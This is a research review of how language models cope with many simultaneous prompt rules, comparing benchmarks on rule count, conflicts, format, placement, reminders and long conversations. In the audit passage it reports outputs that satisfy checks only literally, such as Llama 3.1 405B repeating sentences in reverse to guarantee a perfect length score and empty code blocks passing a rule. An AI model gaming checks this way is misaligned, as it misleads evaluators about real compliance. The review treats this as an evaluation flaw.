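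Vasileva found that rules fail almost independently of one another. The average φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.067 over 601 pairs of rules. That is very small for one pair, but eight rules form 28 pairs, and slight tendencies to fail together can add up. Only one pair clearly tended the other way, with one rule failing when the other held, so no choice of rules makes a long list easy to follow.

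In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attribute much of the decline to growing tension and conflict between rules, and they built a score for the amount of conflict in a prompt. Their diagnosis differs from Vasileva's partly because her filter removes outright contradictions. Her per-rule rate also falls as the list grows, so rules do interfere with each other on average, even when no particular pair stands out. Real prompts have no such filter, so conflict is probably a bigger problem in them than her correlations suggest.

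### Which rules fail first

Rules about counting and ordering deteriorated fastest. Rules about the structure of a text lost 7.3% of their single-rule success with each added rule, compared with 3.6% for lexical rules. The contrast is clearest among rules that models almost always kept when nothing else was in the prompt:

| Rule | Kept when it was the only rule | Average over 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
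| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Start sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Include a bullet list of exact length | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Vasileva's explanation is that some rules need attention throughout the text and others need one action. A rule requiring a certain word is met once the word appears, whereas every new sentence can break a rule about sentence count. Near misses support this. Each check gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so 48 words out of a required 50 scored about 0.96. When a rule forbade using any word twice, texts earned 79% partial credit on average but passed only 28% of the time. Compliance also tended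 to fall fastest for rules with a large gap between partial credit and pass rate (a correlation of −0.58). The models had evidently taken these rules into account but made mistakes in carrying them out.

The explanation fits the forbidden word less well, since any sentence could contain it. A better explanation may be that most essays on the topic would not use the word anyway, so the output can comply even if the rule has no effect. The benchmark has no runs without the rule, so it cannot show whether the rule made a difference. A ban on digits has the same problem in a short essay on a topic such as friendship, which may not need digits.

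Models kept the forbidden-letter rule only about half the time even when it was the only rule, but the rate barely fell as other rules were added. They tended either to use the letter almost at once or to avoid it to the end. Among answers that broke the rule in the main text, 71% first did so in the opening fifth of the answer.

### When two rules contradict each other

The benchmark also includes impossible prompts. One bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No text can follow both rules, so the result shows which one the model breaks.

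When one rule banned a letter and another required words containing it, models used the required words in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of prompt, and almost never obeyed the ban. When one rule banned digits and another required particular numbers written as digits, models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and never met the requirement. When one rule called for alternating short and long sentences and another for steadily rising or falling sentence length, models followed the first in 56% of cases and the second in 7%. All fifteen models favored the same rule in each conflict, and adding two to six other rules to the conflict between letter and word did not change the outcome.

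Models kept a requirement in the example with the letter and a prohibition in the one with the digits, so they do not simply favour one kind of rule. Vasileva suggests that they keep whichever rule took more planning. She cites prompts where models favoured a ranking puzzle over a ban on the letter "r", and linking each sentence to the next over a ban on repeating words. Each of these results rests on only three prompts.

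Her own figures fit a simpler explanation. In all of these conflicts, the surviving rule was the one that models kept more often when it was alone in the prompt. Models kept the linked-sentences rule 86% of the time and the unrepeated-words rule 47%. They kept the puzzle rule 65% of the time and the missing-letter rule 47%. Models seem to follow whichever rule is easier to satisfy, so the more important of two incompatible rules won't necessarily survive.

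### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first told the model to write a plan before its answer, and she compared it with a control that had the same room to write but no plan. With eight rules, the fitted curves give a per-rule rate of 64% in both conditions. Two of the three models followed the planning instruction every time, so failure to plan does not explain the lack of improvement.

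Planning may have failed because the models had trouble carrying out the rules. One prompt required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words, noticed mistakes and revised them. In its final answer, two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length still differed by one word. A plan could have stated the right lengths but would not have made the counting more accurate.

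More room to write did help. DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of following all the rules at once first fell below 50% at three rules in the original test and at five in the control, which had a larger output limit and no plan.

Self-correction meant asking the model to check and revise its own answer. This added 3.7 percentage points to the all-rules rate of GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points to that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but nothing to that of Claude 4.7 Opus. Elder and colleagues found similar gains with their own method of repairing a finished answer, up to 7 points with two rules and up to 4 with ten.

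The last remedy was to generate five answers and accept the prompt as passed if any of them kept every rule. If a single answer succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of following all the rules on each attempt would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five, a gain of 47 points. At its best, the method raised the all-rules rate by only 22 to 24 points for the three models, compared with the 51 to 54 expected under independence. The five answers were almost always different texts, but a model that failed on a prompt once tended to fail on it again.

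With either correction or retries, a model could be given one or two more rules before its chance of following them all fell below 50%. Retries also depend on reliably recognising the successful answer. A few lines of code can do this for a rule about paragraphs, but a rule that nobody in a story finds redemption needs a judge, and some of the apparent gain would come from texts the judge passed by mistake.

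### Swapping words in meaningless text

Kutomanov objects to experiments like these because the rules all apply to the same text. A word limit makes it harder to fit in five required words, so adding a rule makes the task harder. A fall in the score may reflect the harder task as much as a limit of the model. His alternative is a task where the rules cannot interfere with each other in the text.

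Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 2,958 tasks with 1 to 256 rules each. In each task, the model receives a stream of random nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and has to copy the stream with every replacement made. Each rule replaces a different word, and no replacement word occurs in the original text, so every position has exactly one right answer. Each word due for replacement counts as one trial, for a total of 642,430.

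He expresses the chance of a correct replacement as a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1, or a logit of 2.94. Under the easiest conditions, with one rule and a few words to replace in a short text, the fitted logit is 18.81. Because some tasks are harder than others for no visible reason, the average logit has to stay above 4.97 to keep the overall success rate at 95%. Harder conditions can therefore lower the logit by 13.84 before the success rate falls below 95%.

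Two costs use up this reserve. Every doubling of the list costs 0.43, and each rule also has a cost that depends on its place in the list, close to zero for the first eight and rising after that. For a list of m rules the total is:

C(m) = 0.43 log₂ m + 0.041 [ (m^1.74 − 1)/1.74 − (m − 1) ]

The total reaches 13.84 at about 38 rules. A second calculation, made directly from grouped data without the smooth curve, gives about 37. The margin of error is five or six rules. Kutomanov calls the result the model's instruction capacity at 95%.

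The capacity is an index of total load. As Kutomanov points out, it does not mark where GPT-4o mini starts to get more than one replacement in twenty wrong. C(m) adds up the penalties for all the rules in the list, whereas the logit for a single replacement is reduced only by the length of the list and its own rule's place in it. For the last of 38 rules, those two penalties total about 2.8, leaving a logit of about 16, far above the 95% threshold. The capacity could be useful for comparing models on the same test, but so far he has published it for only one model.

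Real success also depended heavily on the share of words that needed replacing. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text used only eight different words, so that every word had to change, and nearly all of them right when the text used 64. The capacity for texts where every word changes is about 18 or 19 rules, half the headline figure.

In a third of the tasks, the model also lost its place in the text, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. The number of rules made no difference to how often this happened for a given text length and share of replaced words. Some errors that look like forgotten rules may therefore come from losing track of the text.

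### Hundreds of required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested many more rules at once, though each rule was much simpler. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

Accuracy declined in three ways. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then dropped quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, losing most of their accuracy early. A test with ten or twenty words would have missed most of the difference between the first two groups.

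Including a word is among the easiest rules in Vasileva's benchmark too. IFScale is difficult because the model must fit hundreds of words into a report that makes sense. Jaroslawicz and colleagues chose words that a small model predicted poorly, and they repeated the request when the answer was a bare list, a refusal or an incoherent report. A model could still pass the test by mentioning a word to no purpose.

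### Newer models

Scores on IFScale have risen quickly. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, describes a 2026 rerun on newer models. The rerun found roughly a tenfold improvement over the limit of 150 to 200 rules that people had drawn from the original study. It tested required words, so it doesn't show that models can now follow ten times as many rules about structure.

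A more varied test has produced mixed results for recent models. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models for documents on a given topic and attached most of the rules to particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" three times. A second version had no outline and applied every rule to the whole document. Code checked some rules, and a model judge checked the others, including those about content.

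| Model | Average score, rules for single sections | Average score, rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The scores are weighted per-rule rates. Strong models followed nearly all the rules when each rule applied to a single section, even in the versions with the most rules. Adding rules to other sections lowered GPT-5.5's score for a given section by 1.5% per step, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

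When the rules applied to the whole text, no model scored above 0.85 in either version, although these prompts contained far fewer rules. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of rules did not explain the drop for the closed models. One possible reason is that a rule such as "use capitals" is easy to follow for one paragraph but has many more chances to fail over a whole document. Rules written for separate sections may also conflict when they apply to the same text. For strong models, the number of rules that apply to the same passage seems to matter more than the total in the prompt.

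Even when single sections score high, a whole document can contain several failures. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on the longest documents with the most rules, which would mean about seven broken rules out of 80 and a very small chance of a document with none.

### Why the published limits differ

A reader of these papers could come away with a limit of seven rules, 37 rules or several hundred. The figures describe different things:

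| Study | Type of rule | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 36 mixed types | All-rules rate below 50% | 7 rules for GPT-5.5 |
| Kutomanov | Replace one word with another | Total load at a 95% threshold | 37–38 rules for GPT-4o mini |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Include a word | Per-rule rate at a fixed number | 68% at 500 rules for the best model |

The same set of GPT-5.5 texts gives three different limits on how many rules the model can keep at once, depending on the measure. If it must keep every rule in at least half of its texts, the limit is below seven. If it must keep at least half of its rules on average, the limit is above twelve, since it still kept 53% of them with twelve rules. If it must keep at least 95% of its rules on average, the limit is two.

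If a model kept each of 37 independent rules 95% of the time, it would keep all 37 in only 15% of texts (0.95³⁷). A report that includes 68% of 500 required words contains 340 of them, but it fails if it was supposed to include them all. That may still be a good result for a checklist where each item has value on its own, but for a story whose ending has to agree with its plot, the share of texts that keep every rule is usually what matters.

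No single figure describes how many rules a model can follow, because the type of rule matters at least as much as the number. *Deconstructing instruction-following*, a study of five models with up to 20 rules, found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the rules.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The format of the answer affected some of Vasileva's results. Models had to put their final text between two marker tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 47% of cases, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the code checked the entire response, which could include the model's notes to itself. A note such as "I avoided the letter j" then counted as a violation of the rule against using that letter. Ignoring the tags is also a failure to follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of how many other rules the model could keep.

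The output limit distorted the ranking further. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the other models were limited to 4,096. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second. Other reasoning models may have ranked lower for the same reason, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's improvement in the planning control suggests. The general decline is much better supported than the ranking, since it appeared in all fifteen models.

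An audit found faults in how the checking code split sentences and read structured answers, and Vasileva corrected most of them before the final analysis. One fault remained in the ranking puzzles, where about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in an unexpected layout. The code also passed texts that followed a rule only literally. In the exercise with matching sentence lengths, Llama 3.1 405B wrote three sentences and later repeated them in reverse order, which guaranteed a perfect score. Of the texts that passed a rule requiring code blocks, 82% contained empty blocks.

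The texts were also very short, with targets of 40 to 60 words. A longer story has more places to break a rule but also more room to include a required detail, so it is unclear whether compliance would be higher or lower in longer texts.

The most serious limit on the evidence is the choice of rules. Vasileva included a rule only if code could check whether a text followed it, and rejected candidates such as "maintain formal tone throughout". The benchmark therefore includes rules few people need, such as beginning an essay's sentences in alphabetical order. It would have excluded all five rules in the debt signature, though many people want a story in which nobody repays the debt.

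## Experiments on wording, placement and length

A developer can write the same rules as a bulleted list or a paragraph, put them in the system prompt or the user's message, and arrange them in any order. The model may have to follow them for one short answer or for fifty turns of conversation. Several experiments vary these conditions while keeping the rules the same, or nearly the same. Almost all of these experiments use rules about form, such as word counts and required endings.

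### Format and placement

According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend using XML tags (labels in angle brackets) to mark where each part of a complex prompt begins and ends. *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for building agents on small models, recommends turning paragraphs of instructions into bullet points, because small models often lose track of requirements in a long paragraph.

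*Prompt Design at Scale*, by Netanel Eliav, reviews two earlier results on prompt formatting. Sclar and colleagues found that changes as small as spacing and capitalisation could shift some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Jia He and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts in plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and bullets with symbols) and the data formats JSON and YAML. No format was consistently best, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the choice.

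In Eliav's own experiment, five newer models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present. They set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the same rules in four formats (Markdown, plain lines, prose and a table) and put them either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

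The near-total failure at 80 rules appeared in every format, but scores near zero leave no room for a difference between formats to show. The per-rule rates are more informative. The table gives the change in percentage points with 160 rules:

| Model | Markdown instead of plain text | User's message instead of system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.2 | No clear difference |
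| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | −8.7 |
| Qwen 27B | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 35B | −4.8 | +5.1 |

Markdown made little difference to four of the models, and Qwen 35B usually did better without it. Results with prose and tables were also within about 2.5 points of those with plain text at 40 and 80 rules, except with Gemini. At 80 rules, Gemini's per-rule rate was 11 points lower with prose than with plain text and 15 points lower with a table. Many of its failed answers contained only the end of what looked like its internal check of the rules, with no essay. The format seems to have triggered a fault in how Gemini separates its reasoning from its answer.

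Eliav concludes that placement matters at least as much as format. That holds for Markdown compared with plain text, but Gemini's loss with tables was larger than any placement effect. The smaller placement effects are also doubtful, because each placement had only 80 essays per model at this number of rules, and the margins of error appear to treat all 160 checks in an essay as independent. One failed essay can break most of its rules at once, so the real margins are wider.

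Post-training teaches models to favour the system prompt when instructions conflict. In this experiment the instructions didn't conflict, and two of the five models followed the rules better when the rules were in the user's message than when they were in the system prompt. Both placements put the rules before the request for an essay, so the experiment didn't test putting them after it.

Format had a larger effect on long reference material. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models a fictional encyclopaedia and asked for facts from it. Up to about 64,000 tokens, recall was nearly perfect in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet did best with plain text, answering 87% correctly. It answered 67% correctly with Markdown, partly because it more often replied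 that it had too little information. Writers therefore have more reason to test formats when they supply a novel's worth of background notes than when they supply five rules.

### Order of the rules

Kutomanov reviews two experiments that changed the order of rules within a prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that models of different sizes and designs did best when the hardest rules came first. Bingxuan Li and colleagues asked for texts containing every word on a list of 3 to 20 words, and varied the order of the list. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included the early words more often, while two smaller Llama models included the late ones more often.

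In Jaroslawicz and colleagues' test with hundreds of required words, a word's position mattered most in lists of 150 to 200 words. Models missed more words from the last third of such a list than from the first third. The difference was small in short lists and disappeared in very long ones, where models missed words from every part.

Kutomanov's own word-replacement experiment gave a similar result for GPT-4o mini. Rules in positions 65 to 128 did worse than the first rule by 1.05 logits, which would lower a 99% chance of a correct replacement to about 97%. The last rules did worst even though they were closest to the text the model had to change. By contrast, models looking up facts in long documents tend to do best with facts at the beginning or end and worst with those in the middle.

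If a model follows early rules best, putting the hardest rule first gives it the best position. This would explain Zeng and colleagues' result for some models, but not for those that favour late items. In a list as short as the debt signature, position alone probably matters little, because Kutomanov found almost no decline over the first eight positions.

### Close variants of a request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether a model that follows a rule once still follows it when the request changes slightly. They wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reworded the prompt, and three added a compatible extra rule that did not count towards the score. The other three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or moved the same rule to a different task. A model passed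 a case only if it passed every variant.

| Prompts that all had to pass | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% |
| The original and three rewordings | 90.4% |
| The original and three with a changed detail or task | 88.7% |
| The original and three with an extra rule | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

The fall from 95.9% to 78.4% is a loss of 18.3% of the original score, the smallest such loss among 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

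Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random, whatever the wording, would pass all ten variants only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better because its failures clustered in the same cases. The 18.3% therefore reflects how often at least one of ten similar requests fails, and doesn't show how much harm a bad wording does. Plain rewording lowered GPT-5's score the least, and adding an extra rule lowered it the most, even though the rule was compatible with the others.

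The result matters most for system prompts, where the rule stays fixed while users' requests vary. A developer who sees a rule work on one request has learned little about whether it will work on others. Small changes to a number in the rule can also matter. When Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in steps of ten for Qwen3-8B, raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail.

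Asking a model beforehand whether it will follow a prompt is little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate from 0 to 9 how confident they were that they would follow each prompt, then measured how often a prompt the model followed had a higher rating than one it didn't follow. The results were 55% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations reached 76%, which is still unreliable.

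### A second task in the same prompt

A prompt that sets a rule about form usually asks for other work too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added a second task to 90 IFEval prompts, each of which already had a writing task and one rule about form. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Code checked whether the whole answer followed the rule.

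Without a second task, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers. Adding a trivia question lowered this by 1 to 6 percentage points, and adding five arithmetic problems lowered it to between 67% and 72%. The drop was largest for rules about the end of the answer. When the prompt included an arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's rate for a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' rates fell by 17. Each type of rule was tested with only six prompts.

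Mittal compares this to prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. A ban on commas applies to the whole response, but the model has to add a closing phrase after writing hundreds of other words. The rule stays in the prompt, so Mittal suggests that the second task crowds out the rule's influence on the model's choice of words.

Her examples suggest that many of the failures have a simpler cause: the model applied a rule to one task, while the check covered the whole response. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it. The code counted this as a failure, but many readers would say the song met the requirement. Another prompt asked for three dog names in exactly three bullets. The model listed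 them correctly but then used more bullets to solve an arithmetic problem, which broke the limit.

Mittal examined 187 answers in which the model did the second task correctly but broke a rule it had kept before. In 169 of them, the model followed the rule in only part of the answer or wrote a required ending too early. Some were clear failures, as when a model told to use no commas in its response used them in the arithmetic. In others, the prompt didn't make clear how much of the reply the rule covered. A writer can fix this by stating whether a rule applies to just the story or the whole reply.

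Rules may also make the second task harder. With a formatting rule, o4-mini solved 27% of sets of three arithmetic problems, compared with 93% of single problems without a rule. But Mittal did not test sets of three without a rule, and o4-mini scored 54% on sets of five, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the rule.

### Requirements and prohibitions

In Mittal's experiments, models followed prohibitions well. Adding an arithmetic problem did not reduce compliance with bans on particular words, and it reduced compliance with the ban on commas only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. In a further test with up to five rules at once, models followed the comma ban every time and the word bans at least 99% of the time. Vasileva found similar compliance for a forbidden word but much worse compliance for a forbidden letter.

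A common worry is that a ban can backfire by putting the forbidden thing into the prompt. This worry has some basis in induction heads, which Kutomanov describes as parts of a model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make the word that followed it more likely. The prompt "Do not mention an inheritance" contains the word "inheritance", which induction heads could copy.

High compliance doesn't show that a ban works, because the banned word might have been as rare or rarer without it. Suppose the word appears in 1% of stories with the ban and would have appeared in 0.2% without it. Models would comply 99% of the time, yet the ban would have made the word five times as common. To detect this, an experiment has to run the same prompts without the ban, which neither Mittal nor Vasileva did.

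Mittal's prohibitions and requirements also involve different tasks, so the success of the prohibitions doesn't show that negative phrasing works better than positive. Avoiding a comma may be easier than producing an exact number of bullets. A fair test would phrase one requirement both ways, such as "nobody pays the debt" and "the debt is still owed on the last page". For fiction, the positive version has the practical advantage of specifying what the ending should contain. A ban on repayment still allows endings with forgiveness, bankruptcy or the creditor's death.

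### Long conversations

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well rules last over 50 turns. They extracted rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky", and removed those that models usually satisfied without being asked. Simulated users then asked a series of everyday questions while one or more rules stayed in force. A model judge decided whether each answer kept all the rules that applied to it. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth, on average over eleven models and for the best of them:

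| How the rules arrived | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule, then two more at intervals | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | Up to 12% |

The 63% is partly due to the number of rules, which rose from one to three during these conversations. But from turn 11, models did worse in conversations that had introduced three rules at five-turn intervals than in those that had started with three. Models are apparently worse at combining rules from different places in a conversation.

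Replacing a rule brought accuracy back to the level of the first turn, even 40 turns into the conversation, so a model can still follow a new rule late in a long conversation. Accuracy seems to fall either because the rule gets further from the answer or because more of the model's own earlier answers break it. After each replacement, accuracy declined faster than it had at the start.

Interference from the old rules might explain the faster decline. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates and had to give the latest value of each item. The more outdated values the stream contained, the less often the models answered correctly.

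The judge's verdict in *SEQUOR* matched the intended one on about 94% of test answers. Most of its errors were compliant answers marked as violations, which would lower scores but not necessarily make them fall over time. More seriously, the software dropped part of the history when a conversation outgrew a model's context limit, and if this removed the opening turn, the model no longer had the rule. The test included only one commercial model, a small one, so larger commercial models' scores may fall less.

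Earlier work found declines over much shorter conversations. Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark by Yun He and colleagues, has 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The second and third turns each add a rule. According to Kutomanov's summary, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from a score of 0.877 at the first turn to 0.707 at the third, and models increasingly broke rules they had kept earlier. *IHEval* (2025) reports that models also struggled to apply a system message consistently from one turn to the next.

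### Repeating the rules

Repeating the rules close to the answer should help if distance is part of the problem. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MMMT-IF*, using conversations of up to 20 turns about a set of images. Up to six rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, appeared between the questions and stayed in force. Code checked the answers. Across three models, the share of rules followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

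In a second version, the researchers left the rules where they were and also added all of them to the end of the input:

| Model | Per-rule rate, original conversation | Per-rule rate, rules repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 97% |

Repeating the rules removed about half of Gemini's failures and nearly nine-tenths of Claude's. The models could evidently follow most of these rules but often failed to apply them when they were scattered through the conversation. Epstein and colleagues also measured consistency by generating four answers at each turn and counting the turns where all four followed every rule. Repetition raised this share from 16% to 43% on average, so most turns still produced at least one faulty answer. People who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the rules, though each answer took them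 about ten minutes.

Mittal also reports a large gain from a reminder, with compliance returning to between 90% and 100%. Her reminder was a single sentence at the end of the prompt that told the model to follow all the formatting instructions above, without restating them. But the version with the reminder also put the rule under a heading in capitals and dropped the original writing task, so the model only had to answer the trivia question or solve the arithmetic. The version without a reminder also demanded an essay or a song. With a trivia question, answers averaged 248 tokens with the reminder and 558 without it. A shorter answer to a single task leaves fewer chances to break a rule, so the reminder may account for little of the gain.

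Mittal's experiment with several rules at once is fairer, because the reminder sentence was the only difference. The reminder raised the share of answers that kept every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Results for particular combinations, each tested on ten prompts, ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss, so much of the variation is probably chance. A sentence that points back to the rules seems to do much less than repeating them in full. But Mittal's rules were also only a few lines above the reminder, whereas those of Epstein and colleagues could be many turns back.

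### Long answers

A single long answer also puts distance between a rule and the words it governs. In LongGenBench, by Wu, Hee and colleagues, models wrote texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens that had to meet requirements at particular places. According to Kutomanov's summary, the models began to depart noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24% of the requirements tied to a place. It wrote 94% of the required parts at that length and 66% at 32,000 tokens. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

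Qwen2-72B dates from 2024, and current models write long texts much more reliably. Kutomanov's word-replacement experiment gives some support for the direction of the effect. GPT-4o mini's risk of losing its place rose as the answer went on, and each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds by about eleven. But copying random nouns is very different from writing a story, where the plot helps the model keep its place.

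A rule about the ending is especially at risk of being broken, since it applies at the point farthest from the prompt. The results from conversations suggest that requesting a long story in parts and repeating the rules before each one should help. But Epstein and colleagues tested repeating the rules on answers to questions about images, so its value for fiction is a guess.

### Rules compared with examples

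A prompt can also include examples of the desired output. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) compared rules and examples as ways to get shorter code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same Python program in 160 sessions, 40 for each of four system prompts. The first was empty, the second gave directives such as "Write the minimum code that works," the third showed two short sample functions, and the fourth combined the directives and the samples. Bohr then asked the model to improve the program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

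| System prompt | Length of first program | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 tokens | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 tokens | 268 | 13% |
| Directives | 1,113 tokens | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 tokens | 126 | 17% |

In Bohr's experiment, directives shortened the first program by 56%, compared with 20% for examples. Code written under directives then grew by a larger percentage during revision than code written from examples, but it still ended up much shorter, at about 1,290 tokens compared with 2,300, because it had started so much shorter. Bohr concludes that examples shape the first answer while directives also restrain later growth, but the directives restrained growth only in absolute terms.

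The examples also affected features that Bohr had not mentioned in the prompt. Programs written from the examples averaged 4.4 functions, compared with 3.2 under the empty prompt. Similarly, a model given a sample passage of fiction could copy its setting or narrator along with the feature the writer wanted to show. But the experiment used one model and one programming task, and code length is a poor guide to the style or plot of a story.

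### Choices for a rule-writer

Repeating the rules in full is the best-supported choice. It produced large gains in all three models Epstein and colleagues tested, and the recovery after new rules in *SEQUOR* is consistent with this. A writer developing the debt story over many turns could add the five rules to each new request with almost no extra effort. The gain will probably be smaller with current models, which have less to regain, and in short prompts, where the rules are already close to the answer.

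One study of eleven models moderately supports giving all the rules at the start instead of adding them during the conversation. Format and placement need to be tested on the model in question, and again whenever the developer changes models. Each test should use several different requests and compare whole batches of answers. Putting the hardest rule first is worth trying because it takes no extra effort, but there is little evidence that it helps. The only good reason so far to choose between "do not" and a positive instruction is that one of them may describe the wanted result more exactly.

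All of this advice is less certain for rules about theme and plot. Canaverde and colleagues left out content rules because they were harder to extract and applied to fewer tasks, and the other experiments mostly tested rules that code can check. Breaking a rule about form usually spoils only one answer, and a reminder can correct the next. But earlier events in a story limit what can follow, so if the clerk pays off the debt in chapter six, repeating the rule before chapter seven is too late.

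## Judged experiments: whether thematic rules steer what a text is about

Code cannot detect whether a story is about debt, so researchers who test control over content use classifiers, model judges or human coders. A classifier is a model trained on labelled texts to assign labels from a fixed list, such as "sports" or "business". A model judge takes a question in ordinary language, so it can check rules that no classifier has been built for. Human coders read each text and apply a written definition.

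Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, used classifiers to check whether models wrote texts with a requested sentiment (one of nine), a requested topic (one of 18), or both. Their topic classifier gives each topic a score from 0 to 1, and a text passes if the requested topic scores above 0.5. This method is fast and cheap, but it measures how closely a text resembles the examples the classifier was trained on. A topic classifier might label the debt story "business" whether or not anyone pays the debt.

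### Topic and sentiment

In an early test, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023), Sun, Tian and colleagues used one-line requests to ask ChatGPT and several smaller models for a sentence about a given topic, an Amazon review with a given number of stars, or a sentence containing certain keywords. GPT-3.5 judged topic and sentiment after seeing five labelled examples of each category, and the keyword score was the share of requested words that appeared.

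| System | Topic | Sentiment | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned for the task | 67.3% | 83.9% | 94.8% |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 66.4% | 84.5% | 97.3% |
| ChatGPT, instruction and examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 98.1% |

With only an instruction, ChatGPT matched a model trained for the task. Adding examples raised its topic score by 22 points, probably because they showed the boundaries between categories. Labelled sentences helped similarly in Cheng and colleagues' formality experiment. The judge was closely related to ChatGPT, and Zaib and Alhazmi warn of circular results when one model family both writes and judges.

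ChatGPT did much worse at counting. When Sun and colleagues asked it to finish a sentence with an exact number of words, it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 64% for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had Mistral Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, continue news articles, stories and other openings, or write very short stories from a prompt. Three paid raters scored the content of each result from 1 to 10 for how well it met the request. They also rated texts the model had written without the request and texts by the paper's first author.

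| Requested quality | Model, no request | Model, request in the prompt | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news topic | 6.79 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Excitement | 6.76 | 7.53 | 7.44 |
| Sensationalism | 7.08 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Irony | 6.92 | 7.65 | 7.91 |

Ashok and Póczos conclude that prompting rivals a human writer on most of these tasks but falls short on irony. This is less impressive given the model's scores without a request. For sensationalism, that score was 7.08, and the human writer scored only 0.16 higher. Either the openings already lent themselves to sensational continuations or the raters could hardly tell the difference, so a near-tie with the human writer is weak evidence of control. The world news result is better evidence, because the request raised the score by 1.1 points.

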